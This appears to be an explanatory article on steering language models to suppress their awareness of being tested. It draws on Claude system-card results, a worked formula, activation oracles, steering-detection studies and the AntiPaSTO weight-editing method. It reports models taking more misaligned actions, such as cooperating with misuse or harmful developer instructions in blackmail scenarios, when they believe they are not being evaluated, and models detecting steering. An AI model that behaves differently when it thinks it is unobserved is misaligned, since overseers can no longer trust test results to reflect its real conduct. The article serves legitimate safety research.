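For Opus 4.5, Anthropic again used random features as controls. These had similar effects, which suggests that part of the rise came from pushing the activations into unusual states. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic switched to neutral sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It used the same kind of control for Mythos Preview, where suppression mainly made the model more willing to help people misuse it. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

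Suppressing awareness of being tested increased deception more in the later Opus 4.7 than in other recent models, according to its system card, as quoted in *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic still considered the effect modest. Its system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier ones, again with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

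Anthropic's results show that steering has an effect in frontier models, but not how that effect changes with size, because Anthropic does not publish parameter counts. Release order can't be used as a substitute for size either. Anthropic cautions that its results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are not directly comparable, and the two snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 show how much training alone can matter.

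The strengths roughly show the upper end of the usable range, because for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose about the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. The drop from 0.25 to 0.1 does not necessarily mean the range narrowed, since the method also changed from vectors at one layer to vectors from every layer, and many small pushes can add up to a large one. With the same method, the limit was the same for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not report the weakest strength that changed behaviour, so the width of the range is unknown. For Sonnet 4.5, it had to use a lower strength in long conversations than in single answers.

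### Why a small effect is hard to interpret

Anthropic inferred from the weaker effect in Opus 4.5 that evaluation awareness was less salient to that model than to Sonnet 4.5. The effect could also be weak because steering removed less of the awareness. If $a$ is the share of scenarios that the model still treats as tests after steering, the rate of misaligned actions is

$$m = a\,m_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,m_{\text{real}}$$

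where $m_{\text{test}}$ is the rate when the model thinks it is in a test and $m_{\text{real}}$ the rate when it does not. Suppose $m_{\text{test}}$ is 0. With invented numbers, two very different models give the same result:

| | Steering removes most awareness | Steering removes some awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios still treated as tests | 5% | 60% |
| Misaligned actions when the model thinks it is not in a test | 8.4% | 20% |
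| Misaligned actions that researchers observe | 8% | 8% |

The experiment was meant to find the middle row, but researchers see only the bottom one. They need to measure separately how aware the model still is that it is being tested, and counting how often it mentions tests is not enough.

Anthropic tried to measure this in Opus 4.6 with an *activation oracle*, a copy of the model that it had trained to describe activations in words. In a blackmail scenario, the researchers applied the oracle to 50 random tokens of each answer and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. Suppressing the "testing" vector nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the unspoken rate was still fairly high. This resembles the right-hand column above, so the model's behaviour when it truly believes a scenario is real could be worse than the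 test showed. However, the count may overstate the remaining unspoken awareness, because one mistaken description in 50 was enough to count the model as aware.

The measurement could also make the model look worse than it is. Anthropic points out that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognizes attempts at misuse, including real ones. If so, suppressing that habit would remove a defence the model normally has with users. The largest increases in misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, which fits this explanation.

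### A suspicion and a known fact

The caracara test, which tried to steer models toward a false fact, was a proxy for steering models that may know they are being tested. If larger models are harder to steer away from known facts, they may also be harder to steer away from the belief that they are in a test. The test's author expects that belief to be easier to shift than a known fact, because it is a vague inference.

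A calculation shows why this is plausible. The log-odds of a belief are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model is 80% sure that it is in a test (log-odds 1.4) and 99.99% sure that a caracara is a falcon (log-odds 9.2). A vector that lowers both log-odds by 3 would cut the belief in a test to about 17%, but the model would still be 99.8% sure about the falcon.

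The Claude results partly support this. Every vector that Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4.5 reduced how often it mentioned tests, whereas the caracara vector never worked in the larger Gemma models. But Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in all 50 research-sabotage scenarios, which suggests that it was close to certain it was being tested there. If more capable models recognize contrived scenarios more confidently, the log-odds they assign to being tested rise, and the advantage of a vague inference shrinks. No experiment has measured both kinds of belief in the same models at several sizes.

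A model might also detect the steering itself and conclude that it is being tested. In *Steering Awareness*, researchers fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering vectors, and the best identified up to 95.5% of vectors for new concepts. The training did not make the models resist steering, which shifted their answers to factual questions 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before. So detecting steering may not make a model harder to steer, but developers can't assume that a model won't notice it.

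### Other methods and AntiPaSTO

Telling a model that it is not in a test can work better than steering it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write a marker whenever it thinks it is in a test. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset, and none of the steering vectors worked as well. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

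*AntiPaSTO* changes the weights, which its developer expects to scale better than changing activations. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part multiplies a column $u_i$ by a row $v_i^{\top}$, and $\sigma_i$ sets its strength. The method uses gradients to find a change in these terms that produces the wanted behaviour. In a comment on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the developer wrote that the method outperforms activation steering against evaluation awareness, but gave no figures.

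The developer also claimed that Gemma 3 showed no clear scaling wall. This is true only in a limited sense, because the larger models needed a search for better settings. Tuning overcame the difficulty in models of up to 12 billion parameters, about a sixth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in which McKenzie and colleagues found a substantial rate of steering resistance. The developer called the work "early days" and was interested in trying larger models.
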